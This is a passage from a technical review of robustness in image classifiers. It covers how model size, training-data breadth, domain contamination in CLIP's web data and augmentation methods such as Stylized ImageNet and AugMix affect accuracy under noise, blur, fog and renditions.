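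where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\tau$ the strength of the shift, $q$ the number of inputs, $h$ the number of hidden units, and $s$ the share of the inputs' total variance that lies in minor directions. The first term falls by a factor of ten if the network becomes ten times as wide, but the second does not depend on width. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks also reduces the first term, though this gains almost nothing once each network is very wide. In simulations with 40 training examples and 40 inputs, both wider models and averages of two models had a lower error on shifted data.

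They contrast natural shifts with attacks. An attacker can use the trained weights to choose a change that targets the directions in which the model has absorbed noise, whereas a natural shift is unrelated to those directions. Hao and Zhang had earlier found that more over-parameterisation makes such interpolating models more vulnerable to attack.

This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which shows only that a small model can't fit the noise smoothly, not that training will find a smooth fit in a large one. Von Berg and colleagues cite a result by Bombari and others in which over-parameterisation is sufficient for robustness in one theoretical model of a neural network but not in random features models.

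### What measurements of size show

Measured corruption errors don't follow the number of parameters in any simple way. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, but ResNet-50 has the lower mean corruption error (mCE). Here, the network's design evidently mattered more than its size.

Comparisons that favour the larger model often vary more than size. D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT lost less accuracy under pixelation than the smaller ResNet-50, but BiT had also been trained on a much bigger image collection. Liu and colleagues compared models within the same family and found that size had opposite effects on how far embeddings scatter in CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP was trained on images with captions and DINOv2 on images alone, so the effect of size may depend on how the model was trained.

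On foggy CIFAR-10 images, where Miller and colleagues' line fits closely, larger models gained about as much accuracy as their results on clean images predicted. Under Gaussian noise, the line fits too poorly to tell whether the same is true. To show that size protects against corruption in particular, a study would need to report relative mCE, or effective robustness where the line fits.

### Which results apply to noise, blur and fog

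The theorems that favour larger networks assume that the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays fixed. In the adverse results of Sagawa and colleagues and of Wald and colleagues, a feature that predicted the label in training stops predicting it or predicts the wrong label. Extra parameters can reduce error when only the inputs change, by averaging out the effects of noise and random features, but they can also help the network keep a spurious feature that causes errors when its link to the label changes.

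The two sets of results also cover different ranges of model size. Sagawa and colleagues found that a reweighted model large enough to fit every example did worse than one too small to do so. Tripuraneni and colleagues started with models that could already fit every example. Error may rise as a model approaches a perfect fit and then fall as it grows further, and LaBonte and colleagues found improvements well beyond that point on two datasets with suitably balanced classes.

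The theorems define the fixed rule in terms of the altered input. Hao and colleagues use the example of predicting men's weight from their height in a country where men are taller. Taller men weigh more on average, so the label changes with the input. A photograph of a cat damaged by noise, blur or fog keeps the label of the clean photograph, because a person would still call it a cat. The theorems therefore apply to such corruptions only to the extent that the damage doesn't change the label given by the correct rule.

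This is a reasonable approximation for weak pixel noise, which is unrelated to the class and spread over so many pixels that it barely changes the large shapes in the picture. But the noise is equally strong in all directions, including those in which clean images hardly vary, and Tang and colleagues found that benign overfitting can fail under this kind of shift. Hao and colleagues' bounds also get worse in proportion to $\tau$, which is large when the noise is much stronger than the natural variation in the minor directions. A wider network may help against such noise, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to remove most of the damage.

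Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail and so reduces the variation in many minor directions. Under Tang and colleagues' condition, this should do little harm, but motion blur at the highest severity cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76% to 10%. A likely reason is that the network used fine detail to recognise objects, which was a good guide to the label on clean images but is missing from blurred ones. This result is closer to the adverse results, though less extreme.

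Blur might cause much less error than fine detail that points to the wrong class. Suppose a linear classifier responds equally strongly to a core feature and to fine detail, and each response is as large as the standard deviation of the noise in its output. By Wald and colleagues' formula, its error is about 2% when the detail agrees with the label, 16% when the detail is missing, as it would be under blur, and 50% when the detail points to the wrong class. Extra parameters could still have increased the error under blur if they let the network fit its training set without learning the core feature better.

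Fog and snow may come even closer to the adverse case, because they add something to the picture as well as hiding part of it. If most training images with white backgrounds show polar bears or ski slopes, a network may treat whiteness as evidence for those classes. Snow in a photograph of a bus would then push the prediction towards the wrong label.

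## What kinds of image a training set must contain

If a network mistakes a bus in snow for a ski slope because its training domain was too narrow, adding photographs of buses in snow to its training set should help. Researchers can test this by changing the training images while keeping the network and the training procedure the same.

### A crop-disease classifier trained in one kind of light

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) present a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. They collected plants in two districts of Bangladesh and photographed them with two smartphones. They kept out direct sunlight, used a uniform background, evened out the brightness between sessions, discarded blurred shots and saved the rest as JPEGs. The network has about 290,000 weights, was trained on 8,694 of these images and scores 99.57% on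 held-out images from the same collection.

They then damaged the held-out images in five ways, at five strengths each, and tested the network again without retraining it. Guessing at random among the 12 classes would score about 8%.

| Damage | Accuracy at lower strengths (%) | Accuracy at full strength (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | above 95 up to strength 4 | 67.81 |
| Blur | above 90 up to strength 4 | 64.06 |
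| Noise | 97.11 at strength 2, 67.33 at strength 3 | 20.16 |
| Brightening | 90.21 at strength 1 | 23.85 |
| Darkening | similar to brightening | 23.21 |

Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how they took the photographs. All the training images had gone through JPEG compression, but none had strong noise or a large change in exposure. This explanation is plausible, but one model trained on one collection isn't enough to confirm it. They had also discarded blurred photographs, yet the network tolerates blur almost as well as compression, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They say that moderate blur leaves the texture of the diseased patches intact. The same may be true of moderate compression, in which case the JPEG files in the training set had little to do with the result. The levels of damage are also not comparable between types. The strongest brightening may erase pale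 spots on a leaf completely, so an agronomist would struggle with the image too.

To isolate the cause, someone would have to train a second network of the same design on the same number of photographs, taken in varied light. If that network also failed on bright images, the lighting in the first training set could not be the reason.

The same experiments show how a narrow test set can mislead developers. Removing augmentation (here, small random rotations, shifts and changes of contrast) raised accuracy on the held-out images from 99.04% to 99.20%, a difference of three images. Removing the penalty on large weights had the same effect. A developer who trusted the held-out score would have dropped both, but Mandal and colleagues kept them because they expect more varied conditions in the field.

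### Why CLIP withstands distribution shifts

CLIP provides better evidence, because researchers have retrained it many times on different data. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million images with their captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss function moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence has the embedding closest to the image's.

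Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas OpenAI's CLIP models lose about six. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible reasons for the difference: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, the captions, the contrastive loss, and the sentences that describe the classes.

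They ruled out the number of images based on earlier experiments. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had trained models on random fractions of a dataset, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts). Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) later saw the same pattern at a much larger scale in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They looked at ten ways in which a photograph can be unusual, such as the object's pose or the background. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion images from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, all followed the same trend.

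To test the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the title, description and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the name of the class in 94% of cases. They trained one CLIP model on the images with their captions, and ordinary classifiers with the same kind of image network on the images with their class labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

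| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The model trained on captions did much worse than the classifier trained on the same images with labels. It is fairer to compare it with the classifiers in the first and third rows, whose ordinary accuracy is similar. It is slightly worse than those on sketches, slightly better on ObjectNet and about the same elsewhere. Fang and colleagues also started training with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised ordinary accuracy to as much as 38.3% but added no effective robustness.

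They then used a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust, YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. They took a network that had learned from these images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The procedure used a word search and no language model. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

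The last two candidates, the wording of the class sentences and contrastive training, also failed to explain CLIP's effective robustness. In over a hundred trials with different sentences for the classes, effective robustness rose only when ordinary accuracy fell, and the rise matched what mixing in random guesses would produce. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness. A non-contrastive method that trains a network to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images gave more, though still much less than CLIP has. Fang and colleagues leave open why it helps.

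That leaves the training distribution, which they describe as more diverse. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the distribution affects robustness than that its diversity is the reason. Replacing ImageNet with YFCC changed effective robustness, but the two collections differ in many ways, and nobody measured how diverse each one is. All the tests used unaltered pictures, so they do not cover noise, blur or other artificial corruptions.

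### Mixing two sources

If robustness depended on diversity, training on two collections combined should give a more robust model than training on either alone. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on images and text from six sources: YFCC, LAION and Conceptual Captions (both from web pages), Reddit, Wikipedia and the picture agency Shutterstock. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million images.

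No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, the best sources were LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, models from all six sources had the same effective robustness. Tu and colleagues also found, among 84 CLIP models, that those trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's collection were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds.

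Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. On each shift, the line for models trained on the mixture fell between the lines for the two sources, so the mixture had less effective robustness than the better source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same line as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

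They also trained a separate model on each source and averaged the two models' outputs. These averages fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. Apparently, training one model on both sources added no effective robustness beyond what averaging two separate models gave.

These results fit poorly with a simple version of the claim about narrow domains, because the mixture covers everything that either source does and still comes second. A training set's breadth may matter less than the share of it that resembles the test images, and adding data of another kind shrinks that share. Effective robustness excludes any benefit from higher ordinary accuracy, so a developer with a fixed supply of LAION images might still gain from adding YFCC.

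### Removing close matches to the test images

ImageNet-Sketch was a fair test of unfamiliar data for models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches, so its success could mean that its training set contained pictures very like the test images, or even the test images themselves.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how alike two images are by comparing their embeddings, on a scale from −1 to 1. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in the training data,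 but 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of only 0.38. This comparison proves little by itself, because a sketch with many copies online probably shows a common object in a typical way and may be easier to recognise.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images from a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images and retrained models on the rest. Deleting the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on it much faster than deleting images at random. When they deleted the least similar images first, accuracy held steady until only about 100 million were left.

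Deleting that many images removes a lot besides close matches, so their main experiment was more selective. For every test image $t$, they found its similarity to the closest image in the ImageNet training set,

$$s^*(t)=\max_{x\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x),$$

and deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t,x)>s^*(t)$. Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.5. Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.5 to that sketch then has to go, which includes copies of it and most other sketches of violins in the same style. After this step, the test images are no closer to the LAION images than they are to ImageNet.

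CLIP models trained without the images that closely matched a test set were only marginally less accurate on that test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches cannot explain most of CLIP's performance, and that some other property of the data must be responsible.

### Removing a whole style

A training set can contain millions of sketches even if none of them closely matches a test sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination. These sketches differ from the test images in content but share their style, so the style is not new to the model.

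To find out how much this matters, they needed to sort LAION by style. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly according to texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine texture, and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified, as in a drawing or painting. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used another 3,000 to set a strict threshold, so that 98% of the images a classifier assigns to a style belong to it. Two more people relabelled 3,000 images, and the majority verdict matched the original label in 93% of cases.

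The classifiers showed that at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions. The earlier study had deleted images that closely matched six test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than ten million, were still renditions. Its models could therefore still learn from many sketches and paintings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same classifiers to extract 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). Their threshold was strict, so they discarded most of the collection, including many ordinary photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed styles. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

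| Training set of 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but about as accurate on natural images. The result was stable for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random LAION images. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was also much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

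This is the clearest evidence so far that a narrow training domain causes failure outside it. The architecture, training procedure and number of images were the same in every row, and only the kinds of image differed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that they did not match the objects in the two collections, so replacing photographs with drawings may also have changed how often each kind of object appeared. Accuracy on natural images stayed steady, so this is unlikely to account for a difference of 24 points.

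Training seems to need a moderate amount of unfamiliar material. A random set of 57 million LAION images, with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions and many ambiguous pictures, gave almost the same accuracy as 16 million renditions. But a very small share may have no effect. About 1% of the ImageNet training images are renditions, and networks trained without them performed about as well as those trained on the full set.

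The two studies of mixing conflict less than they first appear to, because they added different kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues combined collections that each already contained several styles, so adding one diluted the other, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues added a style that was missing. For the road-sign network from Florida, adding American photographs from another supplier would resemble the first study, and adding photographs taken in Japan would resemble the second.

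### Distortions that are rare even on the web

Domain contamination affects corruption benchmarks too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on anything new, and offer three pieces of evidence. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. Using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings, they also found that LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their own new benchmark. Finally, many current models score about equally well on ImageNet-C, while their scores on the new benchmark vary widely.

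The first piece of evidence is the most direct, although it does not show how common such pictures are. The last is weak because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a typical network could do no better than guess.

The LAION-C benchmark uses six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours. Another redraws it as short vertical lines, and a third shifts strips of the image and its colour channels, like a broken screen. The other three cover the picture with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other images ("stickers"), or brighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion has five levels of severity. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat or chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

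Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. The participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a dark room, then had two seconds to click on a class, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table compares the participants with ResNet-50 and with the model with the highest overall score, a large EVA network. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Top model | Average person | Best person |
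|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Shifted strips | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Bright and dark squares | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

A few years earlier, people were far better than networks at recognising distorted pictures. On this test, the top model's overall score is 12 points above the best human score, although people still do better on mosaics and shifted strips. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, between the average and best human scores.

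The model's lead comes from the three distortions that hide parts of the object or change the brightness locally. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues think that the models then use the visible background, which people presumably do less. If so, part of the lead comes from a shortcut that survives the distortion but would not help a model recognise a boat on a lawn. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, with values between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means identical mistakes.

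### Familiar cases or transferable skill

Broad training data could help in two ways. The data may include the conditions that appear in the test, or a network may learn something from the data that also works in conditions missing from it. The difference matters to anyone who can't list in advance what a system will encounter, because only the second benefit extends to conditions they didn't anticipate.

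For drawings and paintings, most of the benefit comes from having seen such images in training. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images from the web, which are far more varied than ImageNet, its accuracy on renditions was less than half what it was when the training set included some renditions. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with mixed data sources also fit this explanation, since robustness to each shift rose with the share of data from the source better suited to it.

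Training on photographs does help somewhat with renditions. The model trained only on natural images scored 17.81% on renditions, where guessing among the 200 to 1,000 classes would score at most 0.5%. In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions step by step to training sets with different numbers of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Photographs evidently help a network learn features that it can use on renditions, but adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for a condition that never occurs in training, but performance there can still be well above chance if the features that the network uses also work in that condition.

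For distortions, LAION-C is better evidence of transfer, because the top models do well on pictures that are probably unlike any they have seen. It is less clear that broad data are the reason. The EVA models are large, and their training includes filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest helps them recognise covered objects. That would be practice at a very similar task. In their results, a medium-sized network trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, while a network of the same general type that had first learned from LAION scored 36.4%. This shows that web data alone are not enough for a high score, but not that they are worse, because the two networks differ in other ways, including how finely they divide the image and how much augmentation they had.

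Training directly on distorted images had a much larger effect than any of these differences. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on about 336,000 distorted images, and its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The distorted images therefore still contained plenty of information that the network could not use before fine-tuning.

None of these studies tested ordinary corruptions as Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested renditions, by removing them from the training set. Their labelling rules counted blurred and grainy photographs as natural if the texture was still visible, so LAION-Natural contains many of them. Someone could train a classifier to find noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, remove them from LAION, and train CLIP on the rest. If accuracy on ImageNet-C then fell by half or more, as it did on renditions, recent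 models' progress on that benchmark would be mostly due to having seen similar corruptions in training. A fall of a few points would mean that networks can learn from sharp pictures to recognise blurred ones, as the crop-disease classifier seems to have done.

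## What training on altered images teaches, and which image features matter

Web image collections contain noisy and blurred pictures by accident, but researchers can also make such pictures and add them to a training set. This augmentation is a controlled experiment on narrow training data, because the network, objects and labels stay the same and only the condition of the pictures changes. Training on noisy images does fix a network's failures on them, as expected if it failed because it had never seen any, but sometimes only for the exact kind of noise in the training set. Researchers have tried to explain this limit by asking which image features the networks use.

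### Noise that looks the same to people

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They altered pictures in twelve ways and collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory, with five or six participants for most alterations. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among 16 classes such as dog, car or chair. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on noisy, blurred or rotated ones. Under strong noise, one of the networks classified almost every picture as a bottle.

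They then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of image. Every copy trained on an alteration far outperformed the human participants on that alteration. The standard architecture and training method can therefore handle strong noise, as long as the training images contain it.

This ability didn't carry over to other noise. One copy had trained on salt-and-pepper noise and another on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Each did little better than chance on the other's noise, although the two look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every alteration except one of these two. These networks did well on all eight alterations they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing scores 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores over 70%. The pictures with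 uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of the normal contrast, so the unfamiliar combination may explain part of the difficulty.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 and got a very different result. For each corruption, they trained a network on all the others at the same severity. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five severities.

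| Corruption in the test | Ordinary training | Training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |

Impulse noise is close to salt-and-pepper noise, yet here the networks performed well on it without having trained on it. Their training set included two other kinds of noise, while the one used by Geirhos and colleagues included only one, and the images were probably less damaged. Networks do fail to transfer to new corruptions, but how badly depends on what else the training set contains. Performance on fog barely improved after training on all the other corruptions.

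### Texture and shape

If networks recognise objects by features that noise destroys, training on one kind of noise may teach them only to recover those features from that noise. Texture is the best-known candidate for such a feature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely on it, using 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. They then showed them to people and networks and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

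People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A separate group of people, told to ignore shape and name the texture, still often chose the shape.

To find out whether a network could learn to use shape instead of texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized ImageNet, texture no longer helps to predict the class, but the outlines mostly survive. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose the shape in 81% of the pictures whose shape and texture came from different classes.

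They also trained a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. On Stylized ImageNet, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. Local detail is therefore enough to do fairly well on ordinary photographs, so a network trained on them can use texture as a shortcut and has little need to learn anything else.

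The next table shows how training on the repainted images affected robustness. All four networks are ResNet-50s, and none was trained on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Mean corruption error (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on both collections lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, so the improvement doesn't come from the network being better overall. Further training on ordinary photographs undid more than half of the improvement.

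The network trained only on stylized images has a strong preference for shape, but its mCE is no better than the ordinary network's. This is weak evidence against the texture account, because the mCE includes ordinary errors, and this network makes 16 points more of them on clean images. It loses much less additional accuracy when images are corrupted. The benefit depends on the type of corruption, however, as its corruption error is about ten points lower than the ordinary network's under noise and 14 points higher under defocus blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network trained on paintings comes to depend on the many sharp edges they contain. Training on stylized images therefore changes more than the balance between texture and shape, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using shape from the effect of having seen each object with an unusual surface.

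### Coarse and fine detail

Yin and colleagues instead divide images by frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns that differ in direction and stripe width. Broad stripes, called low frequencies, make up the large areas of light and dark, and narrow stripes, called high frequencies, make up edges and fine texture. A Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern a picture contains. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so adding it to a photograph mainly affects fine detail. Most kinds of blur also change fine detail, whereas fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

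Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to each pattern separately. Let $U_{i,j}$ be one striped pattern, scaled to length 1. They added it to each test image $X$ with a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r=\pm1$,

$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

and recorded the network's error rate. Repeating this for every pattern gives a map of error rates, with the broadest stripes at the centre and the narrowest at the edges. For CIFAR-10 they used $v=4$, which changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full range of brightness. A network with ordinary training was very sensitive to all but the broadest stripes. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much less sensitive to narrow stripes and somewhat more sensitive to the very broadest.

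If noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse structure, it should improve accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduce it on foggy ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities of each corruption. In the third column, a filter removes fine detail from every picture before it reaches the network. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a varied mixture of image operations that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these also appear in the test.

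| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Fine detail removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

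Noise training raised average accuracy by more than five points, but nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 28%. The filter that removes fine detail is a better test of the account because it adds no noise to the training set. It produced the same pattern of gains and losses. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes coarse structure. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and fell from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise, as the account predicts. But on CIFAR-10, this filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, including fog.

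Another of their tests gave clear evidence against the account, because matching fog's frequencies did not prepare a network for fog. They trained the network on random noise that had, on average, the same strength as fog at every frequency. The network's sensitivity map improved for broad stripes, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with ordinary training.

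Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, which carries most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to the low frequencies destroy an image's normal statistics. A further reason may be that the strength of each pattern does not determine how the patterns line up. Real fog covers a scene smoothly and weakens the contrast of whatever lies behind it, while noise of the same strength forms random blotches.

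### AugMix: many mild alterations

Networks trained with AutoAugment did well on corruptions it did not include, which suggests that training on a variety of alterations teaches a network more than training heavily on one. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea.

1. Choose one to three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
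2. Average the three results, pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original picture, again in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered copy.

Applying many operations in a row can make an object unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original image. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that resembles a corruption in ImageNet-C, including noise, blur and changes of contrast or brightness.

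The network then learns from the original and both copies. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities it gives for the three pictures, and $y$ the correct label. The loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$, it is

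$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for all three pictures, the term is zero. If it gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the term is about 0.19, and training pushes the three answers closer together.

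Training on altered images can help with corruptions that the training set doesn't contain, although the noise experiments alone would suggest otherwise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix lowered the average error of four architectures from 29.0% to 12.5%. It also lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylized images lowered the mean corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

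The consistency term is a form of regularisation, so AugMix addresses two of the suspected causes, the narrow training domain and weak regularisation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested its parts separately with one network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0 |
| Random chains and consistency term | 14.7 |
| Random chains, blended | 13.1 |
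| Random chains, blended, and consistency term (AugMix) | 11.2 |

The altered images account for most of the improvement. The consistency term removes about two more points, with or without blending. It needs altered copies to compare, so this experiment can't show its effect on a narrow training set.

### Corruptions unlike those in the benchmark

The operations that remain after removing those that match ImageNet-C may still be related to it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) represented image alterations as points in a space to measure the distance between augmentations and corruptions. Networks tended to do better on corruptions closer to their training augmentations, and the correlation was strong. Mintun also built a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, with ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Networks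 trained with recent augmentations were significantly less robust to such corruptions. Mintun concludes that these augmentations may not generalise well beyond the existing benchmark.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later reported measurements on both test sets, so the gains can be compared. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows how many points each augmentation took off these figures. Mixup blends pairs of training images along with their labels, and RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply randomly chosen operations.

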